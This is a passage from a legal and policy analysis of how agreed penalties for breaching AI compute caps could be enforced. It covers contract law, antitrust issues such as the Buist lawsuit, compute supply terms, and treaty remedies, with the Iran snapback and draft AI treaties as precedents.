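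New York's highest court applied the same idea in 2020 to a dispute between Columbia University and D'Agostino, a supermarket chain. D'Agostino had agreed to pay about $262,000 in instalments to settle what it owed on a lease. It fell behind, and Columbia claimed about $1m under a clause that revived the rent on the original lease. The court refused to enforce the clause. Columbia's claim was nearly four times the settlement, about the same ratio as $7.9bn to laboratory B's provable loss of $2bn. But Columbia knew exactly how much it had lost when D'Agostino missed a payment, whereas B could argue that much of its loss was real but impossible to prove.

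### Would a court enforce $7.9bn?

The $7.9bn sum explained in the previous section is based on A's gain and the verifier's error rates, not on B's loss. This makes the clause easier for B to enforce in London but harder in New York.

| Test | B's best argument | A's best argument | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlop, England before 2015 | Nobody could estimate the value of lost lead time precisely | The sum is four times the provable loss, and it is the same for small and large overruns | Unenforceable |
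| Cavendish, England since 2015 | A smaller sum would make cheating profitable | B is collecting for a risk borne mostly by other people | Enforceable, with real doubt |
| Restatement § 356, United States | The anticipated loss was much more than $2bn | The parties calculated the sum from A's gain | Unenforceable, unless B can show a credible loss estimate |

In London, B would first argue that it accepted a cap on its own training because A accepted one, so its interest is in A's compliance, not just in money if A cheats. A dangerous model might also harm B's own staff. The £85 parking charge, which was meant to change drivers' behaviour, was acceptable partly because it was no higher than it had to be. B can make the same claim if a formula sets the penalty no higher than is needed to deter A.

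A would reply that the test concerns the innocent party's interest. B bears a tiny share of a risk to billions of people, and nobody appointed it to collect on their behalf. A would also object to the size of the multiplier. Even with perfect verification the penalty would be $3bn, so the other $4.9bn is added only because the verifier misses most breaches and sometimes accuses the innocent. The sum could have been much lower if the parties had paid for better inspections, and it seems odd to call the money they saved a legitimate interest.

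B seems to have the better case in England, mainly because the court would start with a presumption in favour of terms that two rich companies negotiated with good lawyers. The clause would be safer if the sum rose with the size of the overrun, since a flat $7.9bn is hard to justify for a trivial one.

In the United States, B needs evidence that both laboratories expected a loss well above $2bn. An honest estimate of lost lead time, made by the laboratories before signing, might provide it. A spreadsheet that divides A's gain by the proof rate would help A, because it would suggest that the sum was set to deter a breach rather than to compensate B. Sending most of the money to a third party gives B less reason to press weak accusations, but it also makes the payment look less like compensation. The features that make the clause fair and effective as a deterrent are therefore the ones most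 likely to stop an American court from enforcing it.

If the court strikes out the clause, B can still claim ordinary damages of up to $2bn. But with a 40% chance of proof, A can expect to pay only $0.8bn, against a gain of $3bn. The two laboratories could choose English law in the contract, even if both are Californian, but an American court may refuse to apply a foreign rule that conflicts with a fundamental policy of the state whose law would otherwise govern.

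### Judges who reduce the sum

Civil-law countries, which base their private law on codes, generally enforce agreed penalties but let a judge reduce them. Under section 343 of the German Civil Code, a debtor can ask the court to lower a disproportionately high penalty to a reasonable amount, but only before paying it. The court must consider all of the creditor's legitimate interests, including non-financial ones.

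Section 348 of Germany's Commercial Code removes this protection when a merchant promises the penalty in the course of trade, so A would probably owe the full $7.9bn. But courts review standard terms more strictly than negotiated ones. In a 2008 case over a claim for more than €50m for sales of children's heat cushions, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also held that the general duty of good faith could require a reduction even between merchants.

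Reducing the penalty is less drastic than striking out the clause. If a judge cut the penalty from $7.9bn to $5bn, B would still have a substantial claim, but A would no longer be deterred. At a 40% proof rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, $5bn deters a gain of only $1.9bn. If A expects the cut, it will cheat from the start.

### Drafting around the rule

In England the penalty rule applies only to what a party owes because of a breach, so the parties can try to put the incentive in the main bargain instead. In Cavendish, two of the judges treated the founder's lost instalments as part of the price of his shares, and that price depended on his not competing.

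A compute supplier could do something similar with its charges. Suppose it bills A $12bn a year and takes off $7.9bn if the verifier certifies that A stayed under the cap. A then pays $4.1bn if it complies and $12bn if it doesn't, so it has the same incentive as under the penalty. But English courts look at substance, and they may treat a discount that nobody would offer for commercial reasons as a penalty. Changing the wording helps less in Australia, where the High Court decided in 2012 that the rule against penalties can apply without a breach. The discount also gives a customer planning to cheat a reason to choose any other supplier that charges a flat $5bn.

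The laboratories could instead sell each other permission to exceed the cap. If A could do so by paying $7.9bn, a larger run would be a choice rather than a breach. American courts have accepted genuine options of this kind. But the clause would openly treat the payment as a fee, A wouldn't have to stop the run or delete the model, and a laboratory that hid its run still wouldn't pay.

A clause that takes away a benefit is easier to defend than one that demands a payment. A could lose access to shared safety research, a joint testing centre or licences to B's patents. But the benefit has to be worth enough to A. A shared research programme worth $500m a year to A wouldn't outweigh a $3bn gain, even if A were certain to lose the programme. Collection is also easier if a third party holds a deposit that A forfeits when a breach is proved, but the court can still ask whether the forfeiture is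 a penalty.

Arbitration makes it harder to reopen the amount. The parties can choose arbitrators who understand training runs. They can also keep trade secrets out of public hearings and enforce the award in more than 170 countries under the 1958 New York Convention. Courts reviewing an award generally don't correct ordinary mistakes of law, so an arbitrator's generous view of B's interest may be final. But an arbitrator applying New York law is still supposed to apply its penalty rule. The Convention also lets a court refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy. In 1999 the European Court of Justice held that EU competition law counts as public policy, so arbitration does little to protect a cap that competition law forbids.

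### Lessons from the Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020, raises a similar problem of speculative losses. Under the clause, an AI developer would promise to give away part of any extreme profits it earns from AI. A law student later examined what would happen in an English court if the developer broke that promise. The student recommended getting a barrister's opinion and shelved the project in 2023, so the analysis is more useful as a list of problems than as an authority on the law.

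English courts award damages only for losses that both sides could have foreseen as "not unlikely" when they signed. If a loss depends on chance, the judge estimates the probability and disregards the loss if it is too speculative. The student expected judges to be sceptical of AI forecasts until very late. A claim that one company was about to control more than 1% of the world's output would sound outlandish until it came true. The claimant would also need technical records that the developer holds and might conceal.

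A court could order the developer to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance. But English judges have discretion to refuse, and normally do if money is an adequate remedy or if the developer received nothing in return for its promise. They also won't make a developer break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith. A developer close to success could therefore sell or license its technology to a third party that never signed the clause.

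This creates a strong incentive to default. Suppose a developer owes $100bn and thinks a court is 30% likely to make it pay in full. Defaulting then costs $30bn on average, plus legal fees. The student suggested a term in which the developer accepts in advance that extreme profits are not too speculative to count, but thought courts would more likely than not treat it as a penalty. A panel of experts, rather than a judge, could value the loss. But the developer would try to appoint sceptics, and forecasts differ so widely that the choice of panel might decide the outcome.

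An agreed sum for a compute breach removes some of these difficulties. B doesn't need to prove what lost lead time was worth, and each laboratory made its promise in exchange for the other's. But a judge who thinks catastrophic AI risk is science fiction will give little weight to B's interest in preventing it, so $7.9bn will look disproportionate. The parties can reduce that danger by recording in the contract why they wanted the cap and attaching the evidence they relied on.

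A compute cap is also easier to enforce by court order than a profit-sharing promise, because it is a promise not to do something, and English courts readily enforce such promises by injunction. If B learns of a forbidden run in its second month, it can ask a court to stop the run, and the size of the agreed sum no longer matters much. This works only if B finds out before the run ends and a judge acts within days.

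### Why antitrust comes first

A court does not consider whether a penalty is proportionate if the agreement itself is unlawful. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se and condemn them without hearing any justification. These include agreements between competitors to restrict output, which a promise to train less can closely resemble.

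A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety argument about frontier AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't customers. Even so, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, who needn't follow federal policy.

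The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself, because there is no agreement, and highest if they formally commit to stopping. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor fall in between. They are easier to defend than a formal commitment, although one developer's failed test still holds back another's product. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that jointly agree to slow down from companies that invest together in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

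A penalty clause increases an agreement's antitrust risk. Felstead points out that verification and consequences for defection, which make a pause work, also help to prove that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were. Cartels also need ways to check compliance and penalise defection. In the early 1990s, Archer Daniels Midland and four European producers of citric acid divided the market into quotas, and a company that sold too much one year had to buy from one that had sold too little the next. A prosecutor could compare that arrangement with compute payback. Even the £5 clause in Dunlop supported a minimum resale price, which British competition law now generally forbids.

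If the cap is unlawful, A can refuse to pay even though it signed the clause and profited from the breach. In Kaiser Steel v. Mullins (1982), a steel company had promised to pay into union benefit funds when it bought coal from certain outside producers, but it bought the coal and didn't pay. The Supreme Court held that the company could argue in its defence that the promise violated antitrust and labour law, because courts won't order a party to carry out an illegal promise. A payment for exceeding an illegal output cap would probably count as part of the illegal restraint, so removing the rest of the agreement wouldn't save the payment clause.

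### Buist v. Anthropic

The first court test of pacing began on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The case involves no penalty clause, or even a signed contract. The plaintiffs, who want to represent other subscribers across the country, argue that slower progress gives customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

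The complaint relies on public statements, and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in it. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They want triple damages and an injunction.

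A binding agreement is hard to prove from essays and social media posts, and each company can say it was only announcing its own policy. A signed cap with a $7.9bn penalty would remove that defence.

The rulings in the case so far have been procedural and leave open whether pacing is lawful. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026). Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had denied the company's bid to separate itself.

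### Permission and supervision

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had already tried to attach an AI exemption to the annual defence bill.

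Regulators were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption. The request seems to have made little progress since. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether an agreed slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

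Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. That seems right for sharing test methods or reports of security flaws, but it is much less clear for a compute cap.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department and the FTC are also rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the new guidelines to say when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason. Neither a letter nor a guideline binds a private plaintiff, so neither would have prevented Buist. A 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats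 is a popular model, but Mondaq notes that it does not settle questions about the pace of development or release timing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers a little more protection. Courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face actual instead of triple damages. But the Act generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts members' own separate research, as a compute cap does. This is one reason Holland & Knight considers the Act's protection only partial.

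Companies can get stronger antitrust protection if the government supervises their agreement more closely. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can invite companies into voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and participants get a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under an approved agreement. The federal government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Governments have mostly wanted such agreements to increase supply, so using one to restrict training would be an unusual use of the power, and a $7.9bn penalty is hard to reconcile with an arrangement that the law calls voluntary.

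A state can also shield private companies from federal antitrust law if it clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do. California could in principle authorise a cap, but its officials would have to review the limits and penalties themselves, not simply approve whatever the laboratories had agreed.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a federal law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. The companies can lobby for such a law together, since antitrust law generally allows joint petitions to the government. Congress is considering narrower duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, that would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help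 to build their successors. Those duties would produce evidence that could help enforce an agreed penalty, but they wouldn't make a private cap lawful.

### What compute contracts already price

A contract between a compute supplier and one customer usually raises less antitrust risk than a pact between rivals, but suppliers that agreed with each other to impose the same cap would face the same antitrust risk as the laboratories. Compute supply contracts already set consequences for failures, mostly the supplier's.

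Amazon's published terms for rented servers give customers service credits, which reduce a later bill. In the 2022 version, the credit for poor availability across a region rises in three steps.

| Availability during the month | Downtime in a 30-day month | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to just under 99.99% | About 4 minutes to 7.2 hours | 10% of the affected charges |
| 95% to just under 99% | 7.2 to 36 hours | 30% |
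| Below 95% | More than 36 hours | 100% |

The credit is normally the customer's only remedy. A customer that pays $1m for the affected servers gets a $100,000 credit after an hour's outage, even if the outage ruined work worth far more. So the clause protects Amazon as much as the customer, and a court has no reason to call it a penalty.

Large contracts for dedicated AI chips rely more on termination. In September 2025 Nebius, a cloud company, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission about a $17.4bn agreement to supply Microsoft from a data centre in New Jersey. Nebius was to deliver the capacity in stages, and Microsoft could cancel a stage if Nebius missed the delivery date and had no alternative capacity to offer. Two months later IREN, another supplier, disclosed a $9.7bn contract that Microsoft could also terminate for late delivery. Cancelling would cost the supplier years of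 revenue, but a customer short of chips may not want to cancel. When a late data centre held up CoreWeave in 2025, its customer agreed to a new schedule and CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract, although it cut its revenue forecast for the year by about $150m.

Companies can use market prices to calculate the loss from a delay. If a supplier is late with 10,000 chips that it promised at $2 an hour each, and the customer rents substitutes at $2.50, the customer loses $5,000 an hour, or $120,000 a day. The parties can write that daily figure into the contract as liquidated damages. Any court can check it against rental prices, and everyone knows whether the chips have arrived.

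A supplier can't measure its loss from a broken safety promise by the price of a substitute, because nobody sells one. A customer that uses the chips for a forbidden run still pays its bill, so an American court might find that the supplier lost nothing, and would then have trouble accepting even a modest agreed sum. The supplier could point to its reputation or to a government licence it might lose, but it would need evidence that these were at risk when it signed.

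If a supplier can suspend service, the parties don't have to put a price on the breach. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets Amazon suspend an account immediately, on notice, if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon or anyone else. The customer still owes any charges it runs up during the suspension and gets no service credits for the lost time. A supplier could extend that term to any run that the verifier finds went above an agreed number of FLOP. The supplier would then have to be willing to cut off what may be its largest customer, which could take its next contract to another supplier.

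## Agreeing penalties between governments

Suppose two governments, State A and State B, adopt the laboratories' cap and face the same gains and losses. Antitrust law doesn't restrict a treaty between them, and international law has no settled equivalent of the penalty rule. They could set the penalty at $9.4bn, the sum that deters a breach when two checks must agree, with little fear that a judge would call it excessive, but State B would find it harder to get State A to pay.

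### What the law supplies when a treaty is silent

If the treaty doesn't mention remedies, the general rules set out in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) apply. A state that breaks a treaty must end the breach, keep performing the treaty, and make full reparation. Reparation may include restitution, compensation, and satisfaction, which is usually an admission of the breach or an apology. When a treaty protects a common interest, article 48 also lets members that have lost nothing demand an end to the breach and claim reparation for those it harmed. If fifty countries joined the cap, any of them could demand that State A end a forbidden run.

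The rules don't allow punitive damages. According to the commentary, compensation is meant to make good a loss, not to punish or set an example. An earlier version would have allowed damages reflecting the gravity of the worst breaches, but the International Law Commission dropped that provision in 2001. In a draft report that July, the Commission (2001) also addressed the concern that full reparation could cripple a state. It limited each remedy separately, so compensation can't exceed the damage the injured state suffered.

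State B could therefore claim at most its $2bn loss. It would probably get much less, since in the Chorzów Factory case the Court awarded nothing for lost research. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325m for invading it in the late 1990s, although the Congo had claimed more than $11bn.

States can agree on something stricter, because under article 55 any special rule they adopt overrides the general ones. European Union members have agreed that the Court of Justice can order a government that ignores a judgment to pay a lump sum or a daily penalty. The Court bases the sum on how serious the breach is, how long it has lasted and how much the government can afford, so it doesn't depend on anyone's loss. A compute treaty could likewise set a sum based on State A's gain.

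### Consent to a tribunal, and immunity from collection

A court can't award a sum just because a treaty specifies it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, in the treaty, in a special agreement or in a standing declaration. The United States announced in 1985 that it was withdrawing its declaration, and the People's Republic of China has never made one. A treaty between the two that sets a sum for breach would therefore need an article that sends disputes to a named tribunal and lets that tribunal decide whether it has authority over a case.

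China and the United States have both rejected rulings by tribunals whose authority they had accepted in advance. China agreed to compulsory dispute settlement when it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea and dismissed the 2016 award as void. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation for mining its harbours and supporting an armed rebellion. A state that wins there can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, before the Court had fixed a sum.

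State immunity makes collection harder still. A country's courts generally can't hear a case against another state without that state's consent. A state that gives up this immunity usually keeps a second one, which protects embassies, warships and central bank reserves from seizure, so a creditor has to look for property in commercial use. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50bn to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025, and the shareholders still had to find Russian property that a court would let them seize.

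Some states do pay, sometimes decades late. Uganda sent its first instalment of $65m in September 2022. In 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for two warships that mines had damaged in the Corfu Channel. Albania paid $2m in the 1990s, in a settlement that released Albanian gold held in London.

### What arms-control treaties take away

A state that violates an arms-control agreement mostly risks losing something it gets from the agreement. Under Article XII.C of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report non-compliance, and the agency's Board of Governors calls on the state to correct it and informs the Security Council. If the state doesn't correct it within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend the state's membership rights. In June 1994 the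 Board suspended non-medical aid to North Korea, which was obstructing inspections of its plutonium production. The aid was worth little to North Korea compared with a nuclear weapon, and the country left the agency within days.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the conference of member states restrict the rights of a member that fails to correct a violation. If serious damage to the treaty's purpose could result, the conference can recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, and it must bring the gravest cases to the UN. In 2021 the conference took away Syria's vote and its right to hold office, after investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons. Losing these rights probably mattered little to a government that had gassed its own citizens.

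When the United States agrees to supply another country with civilian nuclear technology, Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act generally requires the agreement to let the United States demand its material and equipment back if that country explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. That right extends to nuclear material produced with what the United States supplied, which is a useful precedent for a clause on AI models distilled from a forbidden one. But spent reactor fuel is dangerously radioactive, and nobody can remove it without the violator's help. Some of these agreements also require the United States to pay the violator fair market value for what it takes back.

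The main arms-control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the American-Russian missile treaties, set no fines for forbidden weapons. A lesser-known agreement may do so, and a few provisions resemble fines. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let its executive council make a state pay for the preparations if the state's request for an inspection is frivolous or abusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. Both rules apply to the accuser rather than the violator, and they recover only costs.

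After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq liable for the full cost of destroying its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. That charge fell on a violator, but it too covered only costs, and the Council imposed it on a defeated country that had little choice but to accept it.

### The Iran deal's snapback

The best-developed agreed penalty in arms control is the snapback in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, a participant in the deal starts the process by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The earlier sanctions return automatically after 30 days unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the relief.

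Normally Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, the UN Security Council had to vote to keep the sanctions off, so Britain, France or the United States could bring them back by vetoing that resolution. No court had to find a breach first. But Iran had declared in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, so any government that used the penalty risked ending the agreement.

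This risk helps to explain why the penalty came so late. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, and the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to trigger snapback, after Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and less than two months before the mechanism was due to expire. The Council voted down a continuation of the relief on 19 September and a six-month delay a week later. The UN sanctions returned on 27 September, including an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on financial assets.

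The governments disagree about whether triggering snapback was valid. Politis' *Aντιδράσεις στο ΣΑ του ΟΗΕ για τον μηχανισμό snapback* summarises both positions. Russia, China and Iran maintain that Resolution 2231 closed the Iranian nuclear file on 18 October 2025, as it would have done if nobody had triggered snapback. The three European governments reply that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed, and that the old measures are in force again, along with the committee and the panel of experts that oversee them.

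Mehr News' *سلامتی کونسل کے اختیارات کو سیاسی مقاصد کے لیے استعمال کیا جارہا* (2026) reports Iran's argument that the three governments couldn't trigger the mechanism because they weren't properly performing their own obligations. In 2023 they had kept some sanctions that the deal scheduled them to lift, citing Iran's breaches. France told the Council in March 2026 that it had never violated the deal. The procedure didn't say who would settle such a dispute, so each government acts on its own view.

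In June 2026 eight governments, including the United States, France, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on all UN members to implement the restored sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). The bodies meant to oversee the sanctions were barely functioning. The sanctions committee had no chair and so could not work, and the panel of experts had no members because Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

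On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Eight days later Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the Council's Iran sanctions panel. The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Britain insisted that the sanctions themselves still bound every country.

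The drafters had removed the veto only for the return of the sanctions. Appointing a chair, staffing the panel and renewing its mandate all required ordinary decisions, which Russia and China could block. The penalty took effect on schedule where governments accepted it, and the European Union restored its own sanctions within days. The penalty did not bring Iran back into compliance. It is hard to say how much it added to the pressure on Iran, because American sanctions had been hurting the economy since 2018 and the country has since been at war.

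Two governments could avoid part of this problem by using a benefit that one of them controls directly. Suppose the United States suspended its chip export controls on China as part of a compute treaty, and the controls returned 30 days after a complaint unless both governments agreed to leave them off. The United States could then stop its own shipments without anyone else recognising its decision, but the chips it had already delivered would stay in China. China would also need something comparable to withhold, perhaps rare-earth exports, or only the United States could penalise a breach.

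### Iklé's question

Iklé (1961) argued in *After Detection* that arms-control negotiators were working hard on how to discover violations and neglecting what would happen next. The prospect of discovery deters a government only if it expects to lose more from the other side's reaction than it gains from the violation.

Iklé doubted that world opinion would impose such a cost, because the evidence is often ambiguous and public attention moves on. He also doubted that the injured government could be relied on to respond. If it announces that a rival has cheated, it has to admit that its own policy has failed and ask voters to pay for rearmament, so it may prefer to call the evidence inconclusive. In the 1930s Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles and did little to stop it.

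A larger penalty doesn't solve this, just as it doesn't when the deciding body tends to waive penalties. If there were only a one in ten chance that anyone acted on a finding, the $9.4bn penalty would have to rise to $94bn.

An agreed penalty removes some of the choices that Iklé worried about, because nobody has to invent a response during a crisis. But somebody still has to file the complaint, and with Iran that took six years from the first breaches, even though the clause was designed to be easy to trigger. A hesitant government would find it easier to use a penalty that starts with small, routine charges than one that puts the whole agreement at risk.

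### Why weapons treaties don't use fines

Security is hard to price, which may explain why treaties don't promise compensation, but a penalty meant to deter doesn't have to measure anyone's loss. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1m a day until it suspended a disciplinary body for judges, even though judicial independence has no market price either.

Poland's case gives more support to the worry that paying a penalty looks like permission to continue the breach. Poland replaced the disciplinary body in 2022, but the Court considered the changes incomplete. The penalty had passed €500m in total when it ended in June 2023. A rich government could likewise pay a fine for a hidden weapon and keep the weapon. The treaty's supporters would also have to explain to a parliament why the treaty set a fine for hiding a warhead.

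Collecting the penalty is probably the bigger obstacle for powerful states. The European Commission could deduct Poland's penalty from EU funds due to Poland, but no such fund exists between the United States and China. Difficulty of collection does not seem to be the whole explanation, however, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no fines even for weaker countries. More than 180 states without nuclear weapons belong to it. They also had to consent to the treaty, and they had little reason to accept fines that the nuclear powers would never pay.

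A large fine could also drive a violator out of a treaty, as the Kyoto penalty might have done with Canada. A member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A violator's neighbours would usually rather have inspectors in the country than a claim for money. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that later UN sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

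None of these explanations rules out financial penalties for lesser breaches, such as a late declaration or a refused visit. The sums can be small, such breaches are easy to prove, and a government gains little by leaving the agreement over them.

### Remedies in two draft AI treaties

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has detailed remedies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers a much shorter text that leaves most of the enforcement for later.

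| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | Above 1e24 FLOP | Above 1e24 FLOP |
| Who finds a breach | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, by consensus | Not specified |
| Deadlines after a complaint | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain | None |
| Consequences | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, "Protective Actions" | None specified |

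Scher and colleagues took the complaint procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and cut this to five because AI moves faster. A government must also admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours once the Council approves a visit. If the Council finds a violation, it can choose among the consequences in the table. But the draft doesn't specify how many chips a state must surrender for a given violation, so State A can't work out the penalty for a breach in advance, and the Council would have to negotiate the amount during the dispute.

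A bigger difficulty is that the consensus rule does not exclude an accused member from voting. The United States or China could block a finding against itself, or even an inspection of its own territory. The other could then turn to Protective Actions, which a single state may take on credible evidence without the Council's approval. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the state must first try steps such as sanctions and visa bans. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action afterwards.

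Scher and colleagues base these actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one. If a government expected that striking a nuclear-armed rival would start a war, it might do nothing, which is the outcome Iklé warned about.

A money clause could give the parties a way to penalize smaller violations. Each government must update its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days and report training runs above 1e22 FLOP before they start. The draft could set a fixed charge for each day of delay. Council members can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, so the charge would have to fall due automatically unless both members agreed to cancel it, as with snapback. For a run above 1e24 FLOP, money would add little, because Scher and colleagues would want the run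 stopped whatever State A offered to pay.

Money would also help if a Protective Action turned out to be a mistake. The Council can reprimand a state that destroyed the wrong data centre, but the draft doesn't require that state to pay for it. Chips have a market price, so an agreed sum could come close to full compensation. At the draft's figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, re-equipping a site with 10,000 would cost roughly $310m. A government that knew it would owe that much might check its evidence more carefully, and one that had lost a lawful data centre would have less reason to retaliate with force.

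A penalty clause would help Miotti's treaty more, but the treaty has less in place to support one. Its enforcement article requires each state to take "appropriate measures", to report where its large concentrations of chips are, and to negotiate a procedure for independent inspections. The treaty also leaves the agency that would verify compliance to later negotiation. If two members disagree, they consult each other and look for a peaceful settlement of their choice. A state injured by a breach could rely only on the general law of state responsibility, which guarantees no tribunal and provides no punitive damages.

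The definition of FLOP would also cause trouble. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training with 16- or 8-bit numbers. State A could argue that it owed no per-FLOP penalty for a huge 16-bit run because the run contained almost no FLOP as the treaty defines them. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the total operations in the developer's format or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Miotti's text could easily use that definition. It would also need reporting dates and a body that can find a violation without the violator's consent.

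## Combining payment with retaliation

After a breach, B might want to race, withhold something A needs, or end the agreement. The agreed sum alone doesn't determine which of these B may still do, so the clause has to state how they relate to the payment.

Under a buy-out clause, A can exceed the cap, pay the penalty and keep its model, and B may not retaliate. A payment-first clause gives A a deadline of, say, 60 days and lets B retaliate only if A misses it. Under a cumulative clause, A owes the money and B may also suspend some of its own obligations immediately, whether or not A pays.

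A buy-out makes the cost of a breach predictable and keeps a dispute from spreading, but it turns the penalty into a fee. A payment-first clause gives A a reason to pay, because paying prevents something worse. A cumulative clause weakens that reason. If B will retaliate anyway, A gains nothing by paying, so the clause works only where a court or deposit holder can take the sum without A's help. Drafters can also use different designs for different duties. For example, a payment might end B's right to retaliate over a late report but never end A's duty to stop a forbidden run.

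### Buying out or performing

Trade lawyers have argued for decades about whether a government may keep breaking a promise if it pays. Schwartz and Sykes (2002), in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, distinguish two ways of protecting a promise. Under a liability rule, a party may depart from its promise without permission if it pays for the harm. Under a property rule, it needs the other side's permission, which it usually has to buy, and the punishment for departing without permission is severe enough to deter it.

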